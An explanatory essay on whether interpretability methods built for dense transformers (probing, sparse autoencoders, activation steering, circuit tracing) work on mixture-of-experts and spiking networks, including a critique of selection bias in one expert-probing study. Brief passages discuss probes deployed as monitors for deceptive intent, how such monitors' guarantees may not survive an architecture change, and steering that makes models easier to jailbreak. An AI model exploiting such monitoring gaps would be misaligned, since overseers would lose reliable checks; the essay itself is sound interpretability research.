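# Will today's interpretability methods transfer to sparse and neuromorphic architectures?

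## The four methods and the networks they were built for

Interpretability researchers try to work out, from the numbers inside a trained neural network, what the network represents and how it arrives at its output. Developers design the training process, but that process sets the network's billions of parameters, so people have to find out afterwards what the parameters do. This particularly interests safety researchers because tests cover only the situations that the testers thought of. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) counts a network as understood when people know enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach another practical goal, such as tighter control.

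Most interpretability methods now in use were developed for the dense transformer, in which every parameter works on every input. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) notes that the dominant way to scale up language models is now the mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a fraction of its parameters for any one piece of text. Engineers also build networks with nearly all their connections set to zero, recurrent language models, and spiking networks, which communicate in pulses and suit brain-inspired chips. Whether the older methods still work on these networks depends on what each method requires, so this section starts with the dense transformer and the methods themselves.

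### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. In a transformer, each token starts as a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers, which the model looks up in a table. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first part, attention, moves information between positions. It computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, then brings over a mix of the information at the earlier positions, weighted by relevance. The second part, the feed-forward network, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix and applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result. These entries are the neurons. The network then multiplies them by a second matrix to produce a vector of the original length.

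Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds something to it:

r(l+1) = r(l) + attention update + feed-forward update

Here r(l) is the residual stream at layer l, the vector at one token position that each layer adds to. The feed-forward network receives the stream after attention has added its output, and the formula leaves out some rescaling steps. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by another matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

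Since every component only adds to the vector, the final vector is a sum of contributions, and a researcher can calculate how much of the score for "Paris" came from layer 12. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these methods, calls the additive structure critical for this reason. Density also makes analysis easier. Every neuron has a value at every token, so researchers can average, subtract and compare activations from different inputs entry by entry.

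### Superposition

Reading such a network one neuron at a time mostly fails on language models. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many more are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. The leading explanation is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in very small networks. The paper treats a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents, as a direction in activation space. A two-dimensional space has only two perpendicular directions, but it has room for more than two features if their directions can overlap a little.

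Their toy network compresses a list of features x into a shorter vector, h = Wx, and is trained to recover the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. For three equally important and equally rare features stored in two dimensions, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle. For example, feature A can point along (1, 0), B along (−0.5, 0.87) and C along (−0.5, −0.87), with b at zero. If A alone is present at strength 1, the network stores (1, 0). It reads each feature back by multiplying the stored vector by that feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding the results. This gives 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. The ReLU turns both negatives into zero, so the network recovers all three values from two numbers.

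Superposition breaks down when features occur together. With A and B both present, the network stores (0.5, 0.87), and each reads back at half strength. With all three present, the directions cancel completely. Superposition therefore helps only when features are rare enough that they seldom occur together, and the experiments support this. When five features were always present, the toy network used its two dimensions to store the two most important and dropped the rest. When five equally important features were each present only 5% of the time, it stored all of them, with their directions forming a regular pentagon.

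The first entry of the stored vector acts like a polysemantic neuron, rising for A and falling for both B and C. The vector contains three clean features, but that entry alone does not reveal them. There is even less reason to read single entries in the residual stream, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the neighbouring weights to compensate would give an identical model with entirely different entries. Individual entries have a special status only where a nonlinear function acts on them one at a time, as in the middle of the feed-forward network.

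How well the superposition hypothesis holds for large models is less settled than its popularity suggests. Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear what generalises from their toy networks, and more than two years later Sharkey and colleagues still could not say whether the hypothesis is fundamentally valid or merely useful. It has certainly been useful, and all four methods below look for directions, or for components that write in particular directions, instead of relying on single neurons.

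### Probing

A probe is a small classifier that someone trains on a network's activations while leaving the network itself alone. In the linear case it computes

score = w·h + b

where h is the activation vector, w is a direction of the same length and b is a constant. The researcher collects inputs with labels, say true and false statements, runs them through the network, saves h at one layer and one token position, and fits w and b so that the score comes out positive for true statements and negative for false ones. If the probe then does well on statements it has not seen, the property is linearly readable at that spot. Repeating this at every layer shows where it becomes readable.

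Probing needs labelled examples and a vector h whose entries mean the same thing from one input to the next. It takes little compute. Its best-known weakness is that it can find information in h that later layers ignore. A flexible probe can also learn the task by itself instead of finding the answer in h. Zhang and colleagues rate probing as weak evidence about causes and recommend following it with an intervention.

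A stricter version, k-sparse probing, measures superposition by limiting the classifier to k neurons. The researcher picks the neurons whose average activation differs most between inputs with the concept and inputs without it. If one neuron is enough, that neuron is more or less dedicated to the concept. If accuracy rises only as k grows to 16 or 64, the concept is spread across many neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders

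Probing finds only what somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for features without labels. It is a separate network with a single, very wide hidden layer, and it learns to take an activation vector x apart and put it back together:

a = σ(x W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = a W_dec + b_dec

The encoder turns x into a list a of feature activations, with σ a nonlinear function such as ReLU. The decoder rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of directions, one row of W_dec for each feature. Training minimises

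L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁

whose first term penalises bad reconstruction and whose second penalises the total size of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero. The constant λ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. The dictionary is typically 16 to 128 times as wide as the vector it describes. Given enough stored vectors from the triangle example, a three-feature SAE ought to find the directions A, B and C, and a person would then look at which inputs activate each one and give it a name.

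An SAE is trained on a large number of activations from one fixed place in the network, so each place of interest needs its own SAE. It can only describe features that are roughly linear and rarely active. Even on dense transformers, the results are uneven. When researchers inserted the reconstructions of a 16-million-feature SAE into GPT-4, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power, according to Sharkey and colleagues. They also describe a failure called feature absorption, in which a feature for "begins with e" fails to activate on "elephant" because the elephant feature already encodes that information. This makes the SAE's code sparser but its explanation worse. The training text also matters, since SAEs trained on ordinary web text generally lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat data had one.

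A transcoder is similar to an SAE and also uses a few active features, but it learns to produce a feed-forward layer's output from that layer's input instead of rebuilding the vector it receives. It can therefore replace the layer, and circuit tracing depends on this substitution.

### Activation steering

If a concept is a direction, adding more of that direction should produce more of the concept. Activation steering tries this. The usual recipe takes two sets of prompts, one that brings out a behaviour and one that brings out its opposite, and subtracts the average activations:

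v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

While the model runs, the researcher adds αv to the residual stream x at some layer, where α sets the strength. The weights don't change, and the effect disappears when the addition stops. The researcher can also build v from SAE features, weighting each feature's direction by how much more active the feature is in the first set of prompts than in the second.

Steering requires the ability to modify activations during a run, at a point where later layers will use them. It depends more on linearity than probing does, because the added vector has to change the rest of the computation, not merely correlate with a label. Sharkey and colleagues count steering's successes as evidence that the linear picture is at least partly right.

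Superposition also explains the side effects of steering. In the triangle, suppose B is present and someone adds the direction of A. The stored vector becomes (0.5, 0.87), so A rises and B falls, both to 0.5, even though the edit was meant to change only A. In real models the damage can be harder to notice. Zhang and colleagues cite recent evidence that some steering methods improve surface behaviour but do poorly on robustness, and may make a model easier to jailbreak, that is, to prompt into behaviour its safety training was meant to prevent.

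### Circuits, patching and attribution graphs

Circuit analysis is the most ambitious of the four methods. It aims to find the chain of components that produces a given behaviour, and to show by intervening on those components that they cause it.

The basic intervention is activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) has a convenient example. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and save the activations. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which gives "Rome". Then run the Colosseum prompt again with a single activation, at one layer and one token, swapped for its Eiffel Tower counterpart. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation carried the difference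 between the two prompts. If nothing happens, the difference lies elsewhere, and the researcher moves on to the next layer or position. Ablation is the blunter variant, which sets an activation to zero or to its average and measures what the model loses. In both cases the quantity of interest is the change in some output F, usually the logit of the right answer:

ΔF = F(activation replaced) − F(original run)

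Kevin Meng and colleagues ran a well-known test of this kind. They gave a model a prompt about the Space Needle, scrambled the words "Space Needle" with noise until it no longer answered "Seattle", and then restored the original activations one at a time. The answer came back when they restored activations in early feed-forward layers at the words "Space Needle" or in later attention layers at the end of the prompt. The natural reading is that the model retrieves the fact at the subject and then moves it to the end of the prompt, where it produces the answer.

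A circuit is a set of such components and the connections between them. It counts as faithful if the model still gives the same answer when only those connections carry their normal signal. Testing every connection takes too many runs, so researchers often estimate the effects with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change at each point. Edge attribution patching does this for the whole network with two forward passes and one backward pass. It requires the whole computation to be differentiable, and its estimates can be inaccurate where the network responds abruptly to small changes.

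Attribution graphs work at the level of features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders to replace all the feed-forward layers of a model. In their version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and every later one. On an 18-layer model, the largest such replacement picked the same next token as the original on half of a diverse set of test prompts. That is too low to trust the replacement in general, so they built a local version for each prompt. They added back the transcoders' errors as separate "error" nodes and fixed the attention patterns (the relevance weights between tokens) and the normalisation divisors at their values from the original run. The local version then reproduces the original output exactly.

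Holding those values fixed also leaves nothing nonlinear between one feature and the next. The influence of a source feature s on a target feature t becomes a simple product,

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

with a_s the activation of the source and w(s→t) the summed strength of all the linear paths from s to t. The total input to a feature is the sum of the edges that arrive at it. A short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes at a cost of about a fifth of the behaviour explained.

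The model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the graph shows three main paths to that answer. The words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, and these feed a feature for saying "DAG". "National" hardly appears. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by changing where the model attends. The graph leaves this out because it treats attention patterns as fixed, so it shows what information moved between tokens but doesn't show why the model moved it.

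A local replacement that matches the original model's outputs exactly may still compute them differently. To check for this, Ameisen and colleagues perturb individual features in the original model and see whether later features respond as the graph predicts. They report general qualitative agreement, with some deviations.

### Three meanings of "sparse"

A network can be sparse in its weights, in its neurons or in its experts, and any of these can occur without the others.

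Weight sparsity means few connections exist. A matrix linking 1,000 inputs to 1,000 neurons has a million weights, and training might force all but a few thousand to zero. The remaining weights are used on every token. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) is the main language-model example. Weight sparsity is attractive for interpretability because, as *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out, one weight in an ordinary network can take part in many circuits and do something different in each.

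Activation sparsity means that only a few neurons are active on a given input, and different inputs activate different neurons, though all the weights may be nonzero. Expert sparsity switches off whole blocks of the network, but the weights and neurons inside an active block may still be dense. The different kinds of sparsity can affect each other. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that removing more weights also made the activations in the residual stream sparser. The sparsity of an SAE is a property of the researcher's description rather than of the network, so even a dense network can have a sparse SAE code.

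Sharkey and colleagues list all three kinds among the ways to build networks that are easier to decompose. They add that many attempts to force activations to be interpretable reduce performance and allow superposition to return.

### Mixture-of-experts layers

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) transformer keeps attention and the residual stream, and splits the feed-forward layer into N smaller networks, the experts E₁ to E_N. A router gives each expert a score for the current token, the layer keeps the top few, and the output is

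y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

where gᵢ is a weight that depends on the router's scores and is zero for every expert outside the top few. Suppose there are four experts with scores 2, 1, 0.1 and −1, and the layer keeps two. One common rule exponentiates the two winning scores and divides by their sum, which gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The output is then 0.73·E₁(x) + 0.27·E₂(x), and the other two experts do not run at all.

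The routing ratio, N_A/N, is the fraction of a model's N experts that are active for each token. Herbst and colleagues report a ratio of 0.25 for Mixtral-8x7B, an early open MoE model, and about 0.06 for the newer Qwen3-30B-A3B. Results from toy models suggest that sparser routing reduces superposition.

Two differences from a dense layer affect the methods above. First, the neurons of an expert that did not run have no activations to probe, which leaves gaps in averages over all tokens. Second, the choice of experts changes abruptly. In the example, small changes to x alter the output smoothly as long as the second expert's score stays above the third's. When the order flips, the third expert replaces the second, and a gradient taken on one side of the flip carries no information about the other side.

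### Spiking neurons

Spiking networks depart further from the transformer, because their neurons have a memory and send pulses instead of numbers. The standard unit goes back to 1907, when the French physiologist Louis Lapicque stimulated the nerve of a frog's leg and timed how long the leg took to twitch. He concluded that a nerve cell behaves roughly like a leaky electrical store, a capacitor with a resistor across it. The modern version is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Eshraghian, Ward and colleagues (2021), in *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning*, write its update as

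U[t] = βU[t−1] + WX[t] − S[t−1]θ

S[t] = 1 if U[t] > θ, and 0 otherwise

U is the membrane potential, the neuron's internal state. At each time step, U decays by the factor β, takes in the weighted input WX, and loses the threshold θ if the neuron fired on the previous step. S is the output, which is either a spike or nothing.

With their sample values, β = 0.9, W = 0.5 and θ = 1, suppose the potential starts at zero and the input is a constant 1. The potential rises to 0.5, then 0.95, then 1.355, and the neuron fires at step 3. The reset and the leak bring it to 0.72 at step 4, and the neuron fires again at steps 5, 8 and 10, so a constant input produces unevenly spaced spikes. Some designs use a hard reset, one of two options that *AR-LIF* (2025) describes, which returns the potential to zero after a spike. With the same numbers, a hard-reset neuron fires at steps 3, 6 and 9.

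A single time step therefore reveals little about such a neuron. Its state depends on its past, and its output may carry information in the number of spikes, their timing, or both. The threshold is also a hard step, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined, and this complicates any method that uses gradients. Such neurons save energy on neuromorphic hardware, where each one updates only when a spike reaches it. Very large models seldom keep the full dynamics, which are hard to train in parallel on ordinary chips. *SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) instead rounds activations to integers and expands them into spikes when the model runs.

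### Three things that might transfer

Whether interpretability "transfers" to another architecture can mean three different things, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the others.

A method transfers if it still gives valid results on the new network. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies circuit tracing to diffusion models, which make images by removing noise step by step. It follows largely the same procedure of training transcoders, holding attention and normalisation fixed, and tracing the linear paths that remain. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does much the same for a model that takes both images and text. However, the explanations can become narrower when a method is transferred. A *DifFRACT* graph explains one feature at one layer, position and denoising step, not a whole image.

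A finding about the old network transfers if it is also true of the new one. The Space Needle experiment located factual recall in early feed-forward layers, with attention carrying the fact to the end of the prompt. A recurrent model without attention has to move the fact some other way. Patching might still work on that model but locate recall in a different place, so the method would transfer without the finding.

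Evidence transfers if the safety conclusion it supports still holds after the architecture changes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces how researchers adapted probes from diagnostic tools into monitors that flag high-stakes conversations or signs of deceptive intent. A developer might measure that a probe on a dense model misses one deceptive answer in a hundred, cite that figure as a reason to release the model, and then replace it with an MoE model that does equally well on every capability test. The probe would need at least retraining, because its direction refers to the old model's activations. A retrained probe may work, but the miss rate of one in a hundred was measured with the old probe on the dense model.

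Sharkey and colleagues list both the transfer of methods and the transfer of findings as open questions. The vast majority of the mechanistic research they reviewed covers convolutional networks, which process images, and two families of transformer text models, BERT and GPT. They observe that because so much of the work is on transformers, it does not separate what is true of neural networks in general from what is true of the model being studied. This problem bears on what they call the universality hypothesis, that different networks learn similar features and circuits. Testing it requires comparisons across architectures. When they wrote in January 2025, they could point to only a few, mostly attempts to apply methods from transformers and convolutional networks to recurrent language models.

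## Probing the experts of mixture-of-experts models

Probing is the least demanding of the four methods, and it has produced one of the boldest claims about mixture-of-experts models. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst and colleagues conclude that neurons inside experts are consistently less polysemantic than neurons in dense feed-forward layers, and that the gap widens as routing gets sparser. If they are right, developers who are moving towards more experts with fewer active per token to improve performance are also making their models easier to interpret. The claim depends on k-sparse probing and on how the researchers chose which probe scores to report.

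### How k-sparse probing works

The recipe comes from Wes Gurnee and colleagues, who published it in 2023. Take a concept such as "this token is in a superscript" in LaTeX, the markup language for mathematical documents. The researcher records the neurons of one component, either a dense feed-forward layer or a single expert, on tokens that fit the concept and tokens that don't. Each neuron j gets a score:

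a_j = | mean of h_j on positive tokens − mean of h_j on negative tokens |

Suppose neuron 1 averages 2.0 on superscripts and 0.1 elsewhere, neuron 2 averages 0.8 and 0.6, and neuron 3 averages 0.3 and 1.5. The scores are 1.9, 0.2 and 1.2. With k = 1 the researcher keeps only neuron 1, and with k = 2 also neuron 3. A logistic regression then learns to turn the kept activations into a probability that the concept is present:

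p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

The last step is to score the probe on tokens that were not used to train it. Herbst and colleagues use the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the probe's positive answers that are right and recall R is the share of real positives it finds. They repeat this for k = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, to see how many neurons the probe needs for each concept.

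A high score at k = 1 is weaker evidence of monosemanticity than it looks, because it shows only that the neuron separates superscripts from the negative tokens in the sample. The neuron might also respond to French recipes, and the probe would not detect this if the sample contained none.

### Twelve models and 58 concepts

Herbst and colleagues probed six dense models and six MoE models. Of their 58 concepts, 16 are parts of speech, 12 concern LaTeX, 20 concern code (loops, comments, function calls) and 10 are simple properties of text, such as containing a digit. They started with 5,000 tokens per concept, half positive and half negative. For each expert, they kept only the tokens the router sent to it, trained the probe on three quarters of those and tested it on the rest.

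They did this for every layer of every model and, in the MoE models, for every expert. For each concept and each k, they reported the best result anywhere in the model. They paired models by active parameters, the number used to process each token. For example, they compared Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion, with the dense Qwen3-4B.

The MoE models scored higher than the dense models in all four categories. Their lead was largest at k = 1, where the best expert often scored close to its maximum, and their scores varied less from concept to concept. To test whether a larger total parameter count explained the lead, Herbst and colleagues compared OLMoE-1B-7B, which has 7 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion per token, with the dense OLMo-7B, which uses all 7 billion, and OLMoE still scored higher. Scores also rose as the routing ratio fell. Mixtral-8x7B, with a ratio of 0.25,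 scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, with a ratio of about 0.06.

### The toy model behind the hypothesis

Experiments on very small networks support the idea that routing should reduce superposition. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) takes the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, which compresses a list of features and recovers it, and splits the network into experts. Each expert e has its own matrix Wᵉ, and a router picks which experts compress and rebuild each input. One dense network stored 100 features in 20 dimensions, and the MoE networks compared with it divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts.

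Superposition can be measured by features per dimension, which is the summed squared length of the feature directions divided by the number of dimensions. In a mixture-of-experts model, this value is averaged over the experts, weighted by how much each is used. A value above 1 means superposition. The dense network had the highest value, and the value fell towards 1 as the number of experts grew. Routing explains this, because features in different experts can't interfere with each other. The dense network still reconstructed its inputs better at every level of feature sparsity, although the gap narrowed with more experts.

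Dense toy networks show phase changes. As a feature becomes rarer or more important, the network switches abruptly between ignoring it, giving it its own dimension and storing it in superposition. Chaudhari and colleagues looked for these phase changes in networks with two or three experts, only one active at a time, and found mostly gradual transitions. They attribute the difference to the router, which sends each expert only some of the inputs and so changes what the expert learns. At intermediate feature sparsity, solutions with and without superposition also had similar losses, so the trained networks did not consistently settle on either.

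This supports the hypothesis only indirectly. In the comparison of 4, 10 and 20 experts, the routing ratio stayed between 0.2 and 0.25, so the trend is with the number of experts, not the ratio. Chaudhari and colleagues also use "monosemantic" to mean free of superposition. Features can be perfectly separate as directions without lining up with individual neurons, and a k = 1 probe would then fail. Large experts do apply a nonlinear function to each neuron, which is some reason to expect features to line up with neurons, but the toy result doesn't establish that they do.

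### How much could selection explain?

Searching for the best expert gives MoE models many more chances to score well than dense models. OLMoE has 16 layers of 64 experts, or 1,024 candidates for each concept, while OLMo-7B has 32 layers and therefore 32 candidates. If the scores differed only by random noise, the best of 1,024 candidates would score about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 32 about 2.1.

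The noise is larger for experts, too. A dense layer's probe has a test set of 1,250 tokens, a quarter of 5,000. An OLMoE expert receives an eighth of all tokens on average, which leaves about 156 for the test. Suppose that every probe in four of the models had a true score of 0.80, and treat F1 as a simple proportion with bell-shaped errors:

| Model | Routing ratio | Candidates | Test tokens per candidate | Standard deviation | Expected best score |
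|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | none | 32 | 1,250 | 0.011 | 0.82 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.25 | 256 | 313 | 0.023 | 0.86 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.125 | 1,024 | 156 | 0.032 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.06 | 6,144 | 78 | 0.045 | 0.97 |

So four models with identical neurons would produce both main results, the MoE advantage and the trend with the routing ratio. The real effect of selection is probably smaller, because some experts are surely better than others for a given concept, and different probes share tokens, so their errors are not independent. But the average scores in Herbst and colleagues' comparison of the OLMo models are all above roughly 0.8, so even a bias of a few hundredths would matter.

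Herbst and colleagues describe only a training set and a test set, and they say that all reported scores come from the test set. They therefore appear to have used the same test tokens to pick the highest-scoring expert and to report its score. A third set of tokens would remove this problem, because they could train the probes on one set, pick the expert on the second and report its score on the third.

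The filter on routed tokens may add a second bias. Herbst and colleagues balanced positives and negatives before filtering, and their description mentions no rebalancing afterwards. If an expert receives 90 positive tokens and 10 negative ones, a probe that ignores its neuron and labels every token positive has a precision of 0.9, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.95. On the balanced set for a dense layer, the same probe has an F1 of 0.67. Searching for the best expert would tend to select such unbalanced cases, and their high scores would come from the routing rather than the neuron. Filtering can also make the task harder, since a probe on an expert that receives mostly mathematics has to distinguish superscripts from other mathematics. Which effect is larger will depend on the concept.

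The paper's controls don't equalize the number of candidate neurons. Searching all layers ensures that no model scores worse because the wrong layer was probed, and the comparison with OLMo-7B controls for total parameters. But OLMoE also has more feed-forward neurons than OLMo-7B (about 1.05 million to 350,000), so it has more chances to contain one dedicated neuron even if its typical neuron is no more specialized.

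Someone who wants to detect one concept needs only one good neuron, and can confirm that it works on fresh tokens. But the broader claim, that expert neurons in general are less polysemantic, needs a fairer comparison. One could draw 32 random experts and take the best of those, or cut each dense layer into blocks the size of an expert and search the blocks as well. Herbst and colleagues have published their code and the probing results for all 12 models, so this should not take much work to check.

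### What a whole expert does

Herbst and colleagues go on to treat the expert itself as the thing to interpret. If most of its neurons are clean and the router sends it related tokens, they argue, a short description should cover the whole expert. They ran two million tokens of text through the models in snippets of 32 and ranked the snippets for each expert by

g(x) · ‖E(x)‖

the length of the vector that the expert adds to the residual stream. A language model read 20 of the top 40 snippets, along with the tokens that the expert made more likely, and wrote a one-sentence label. A second model then used the label to tell 10 other top snippets from 10 that belonged to other experts. Most labels scored above 0.8.

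Earlier researchers disagreed about whether experts specialise in broad subjects, such as biology, or in particular tokens and bits of syntax. Herbst and colleagues propose instead that experts specialise in narrow tasks. One expert in the last layer of OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX formulas. Another completes terms from role-playing games, and one in Qwen3 handles the administrative geography of Iran.

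The test used new sentences written to fit the labels of 30 OLMoE experts. For "We need to address the elephant in the room", the expert should run at the second "the" and promote "room". In most cases, the expert was among the top eight contributors to the expected word. This criterion is easy to meet because OLMoE runs exactly eight experts per token, so any expert that runs and contributes positively qualifies. The controls are more informative. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time. The labels therefore predict routing to some extent, but the test didn't include switching experts off to see whether the answer changed.

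The labels look much worse on ordinary text. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) applied the same labelling method to OLMoE and scored it on 15 snippets that used the expert and 85 that didn't, without restricting the positives to the strongest cases. The average F1 was 0.31, little better than the 0.26 a judge would get by always answering "active", and 19% of the descriptions scored zero. Lasy et al. point out that the same judge would get 0.67 on a test with ten positives and ten negatives. Their scoring model also demanded a closer match between label and context, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

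The choice of examples explains much of the difference. Herbst and colleagues worked from the 40 snippets where an expert had its strongest effect, out of about 62,500 in two million tokens. A label can describe those 40 well and miss most of what the expert does, as some of their own failures show. One expert got the label "achievement and overcoming verbs". The expert was active whenever the label applied, but the label covered only a tenth of the cases where the expert was active, because the expert also responded to verbs like "pull" and "call".

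Lasy and colleagues argue that each expert covers a collection of unrelated topics. They trained or reused sparse autoencoders, found the 20 features that best predicted the use of each expert, and sorted the features into about 50 groups by meaning. A pure specialist's features would all fall into one group. The average expert's features covered 10.8 groups in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b, against 16.6 for a random assignment. One expert was used both for C and C++ preprocessor directives and for spices and herbs. A broad subject such as medicine could well occupy several of the 50 groups, so a count of 11 somewhat overstates how mixed the experts are, but a count that high is still hard to reconcile with a one-sentence label for each expert. Descriptions built from each expert's top 45 features raised the average F1 to 0.60 on OLMoE and 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b.

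They suggest two reasons why a single expert handles a mixture of topics. First, topics that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference, much as rare features can share a dimension in the toy networks. Second, training usually penalises uneven use of experts, so if a batch of text covers only a few topics, the router has to spread each topic over many experts.

This account is compatible with some experts mattering a lot to one subject. In *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, Do, Le and Tran (2026) picked the expert most associated with mathematics in each of ten models and tripled its routing weight. All ten models did better on a sample of mathematics questions, by between 3% and 45%. This is good evidence that these experts help with mathematics, but, as Lasy and colleagues say of similar findings, it doesn't follow that mathematics is all they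 do. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) reports that models use a "standing committee" of experts whatever the subject, and that more peripheral experts supply the specialist knowledge. Attribution graphs of MoE models also suggest that single experts are polysemantic.

### Reading the router's choices

Even if single experts are hard to describe briefly, the list of experts that ran on a token might still contain information about that token. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2025) tests whether routing depends on meaning. The first experiment uses the same word in two contexts, where its sense may differ, as in "carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water". The second replaces one word in a sentence, for example changing "glorious" in "My last show was glorious" to "splendid" or "notable".

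For each pair they counted the shared experts, o, and corrected for chance. Two random choices of k experts from N share k²/N on average, so the score is

(o − k²/N) / (k − k²/N)

DeepSeek-R1 routes each token to 8 of 256 experts in each layer, so two tokens would share an average of 0.25 experts by chance. If they share five, the score is (5 − 0.25)/(8 − 0.25), or 0.61. A score of 1 means the tokens use the same eight experts, and 0 means they overlap no more than chance.

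In all six models tested, overlap was higher when the meaning stayed the same. The effect was strongest in the middle layers and generally grew with model size, but averaged over layers it was only a few hundredths of the scale. A difference that small is easy to detect over a thousand sentence pairs but would not reliably reveal the sense of one word in one sentence.

Routes are more informative when researchers follow them through several layers. *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models* (Antoine, Bechet and Langlais, 2025) found that a token's path predicted its part of speech with high accuracy in six models. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) followed the colon through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The colon took visibly different paths depending on whether it introduced a list or explanation, separated hours from minutes,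 or marked a type in Python code. In gpt-oss-20b, tokens that shared a path through nine middle layers formed coherent groups across languages, such as "overseas" and its Chinese equivalents.

However, with 32 experts per layer, there are about 35 trillion possible nine-layer paths, so tokens that share one probably have similar activations anyway. When Ye and colleagues clustered the activations directly, at least 95% of the groups were interpretable, whether they used the part of the activation that the router reads or the part it ignores. Ten tokens sampled from a group included 4.3 distinct ones on average for the part the router reads, compared with 1.1 for the part it ignores. Routing therefore seems to follow a token's function more than its spelling.

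The router computes its scores by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, so a probe on the full residual stream has access to everything the router uses and more. The advantage of routes is that a monitor would have to store only a few expert indices per layer instead of thousands of activations. So far, these experiments cover word senses, grammar and topics, which are much easier to label than deception or harmful intent.

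## Tracing circuits through a router

Circuit analysis of a mixture-of-experts model has to account for the experts that didn't run, which probing can ignore. Tracing a circuit means finding what caused the output, and part of the cause is that the router picked some experts over others. Most tracing methods estimate causes from gradients, which carry no information about what an idle expert would have done.

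### A switch in the middle of the network

Take a layer with a single number x as its input and two experts. Expert A outputs 2x and runs when x is above 1. Expert B outputs −x and runs otherwise. At x = 1.1 the output is 2.2 and the slope is 2, so the gradient-based estimate for x = 0.9 is

2.2 + 2 × (0.9 − 1.1) = 1.8

The true output is −0.9, because the router has switched to B. As x falls from 1.1 to 0.9, the output falls gradually from 2.2 to 2, drops at once to −1, and then rises gradually to −0.9. The gradient at 1.1 can't be used to predict the drop, because it would be the same even if B output −1,000x.

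Real routers usually keep several experts and weight their outputs, which helps a little. In the earlier example with four experts, raising the first score from 2 to 2.5 shifts the two winners' weights from 0.73 and 0.27 to 0.82 and 0.18. A gradient tracks that shift but misses the moment of a swap. Two experts that tie for the last place have the same weight g, so at that moment the output jumps by

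g × (E_new(x) − E_old(x))

With A and B, g is 1 and the jump is −3. If a layer ran eight equally weighted experts and swapped A for B, the jump would be about −0.38. A single swap may therefore distort an estimate only slightly in a model that runs many experts per token. But a token passes through dozens of layers, and a swap in one layer changes the input to every later router.

Activation patching doesn't have this problem, because it runs the real model with the router working. But it needs a separate run for each component, and it combines the effect of switching experts with the effect that remains when the experts stay the same. A second patched run, with the original experts forced to stay on, would separate the two. In the example, the total change is −3.1. The change is −0.4 when A stays on, so switching experts accounts for the other −2.7.

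### What a fixed route leaves out

Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, and a router's output can be held fixed in the same way. If the chosen experts and their routing weights are constants, the layer is a weighted sum of ordinary feed-forward networks. The resulting graph can be as exact for the prompt being studied as one for a dense model.

Fixing the route creates a second blind spot, like the one that hid the role of "National" in the "DAG" graph of Ameisen and colleagues. In an MoE model, a word might matter only because it changes which expert processes a later token, and a graph with a fixed route would omit that influence.

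Routes are in one respect easier to explain than attention patterns. An attention score multiplies two vectors that both depend on the input. A router score is a fixed vector r multiplied by the residual stream h, apart from some rescaling, so the gap between the winning expert and the runner-up is

score_A − score_B = (r_A − r_B) · h

Because h is a sum of contributions, the gap is too. Suppose the gap is 0.5 and a feature for Python code contributes 0.7. Without that feature, the gap would be −0.2, and B would have run.

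Lasy and colleagues used an approximation of this kind to choose the SAE features they used to describe experts. They ranked features by how much removing each one would affect the router's selection of an expert. In gpt-oss-20b, SAE features predicted the router's choices with an average F1 of 0.73. The descriptions cover an expert's behaviour over many prompts, but they don't explain why the router sent a particular token in a prompt to particular experts.

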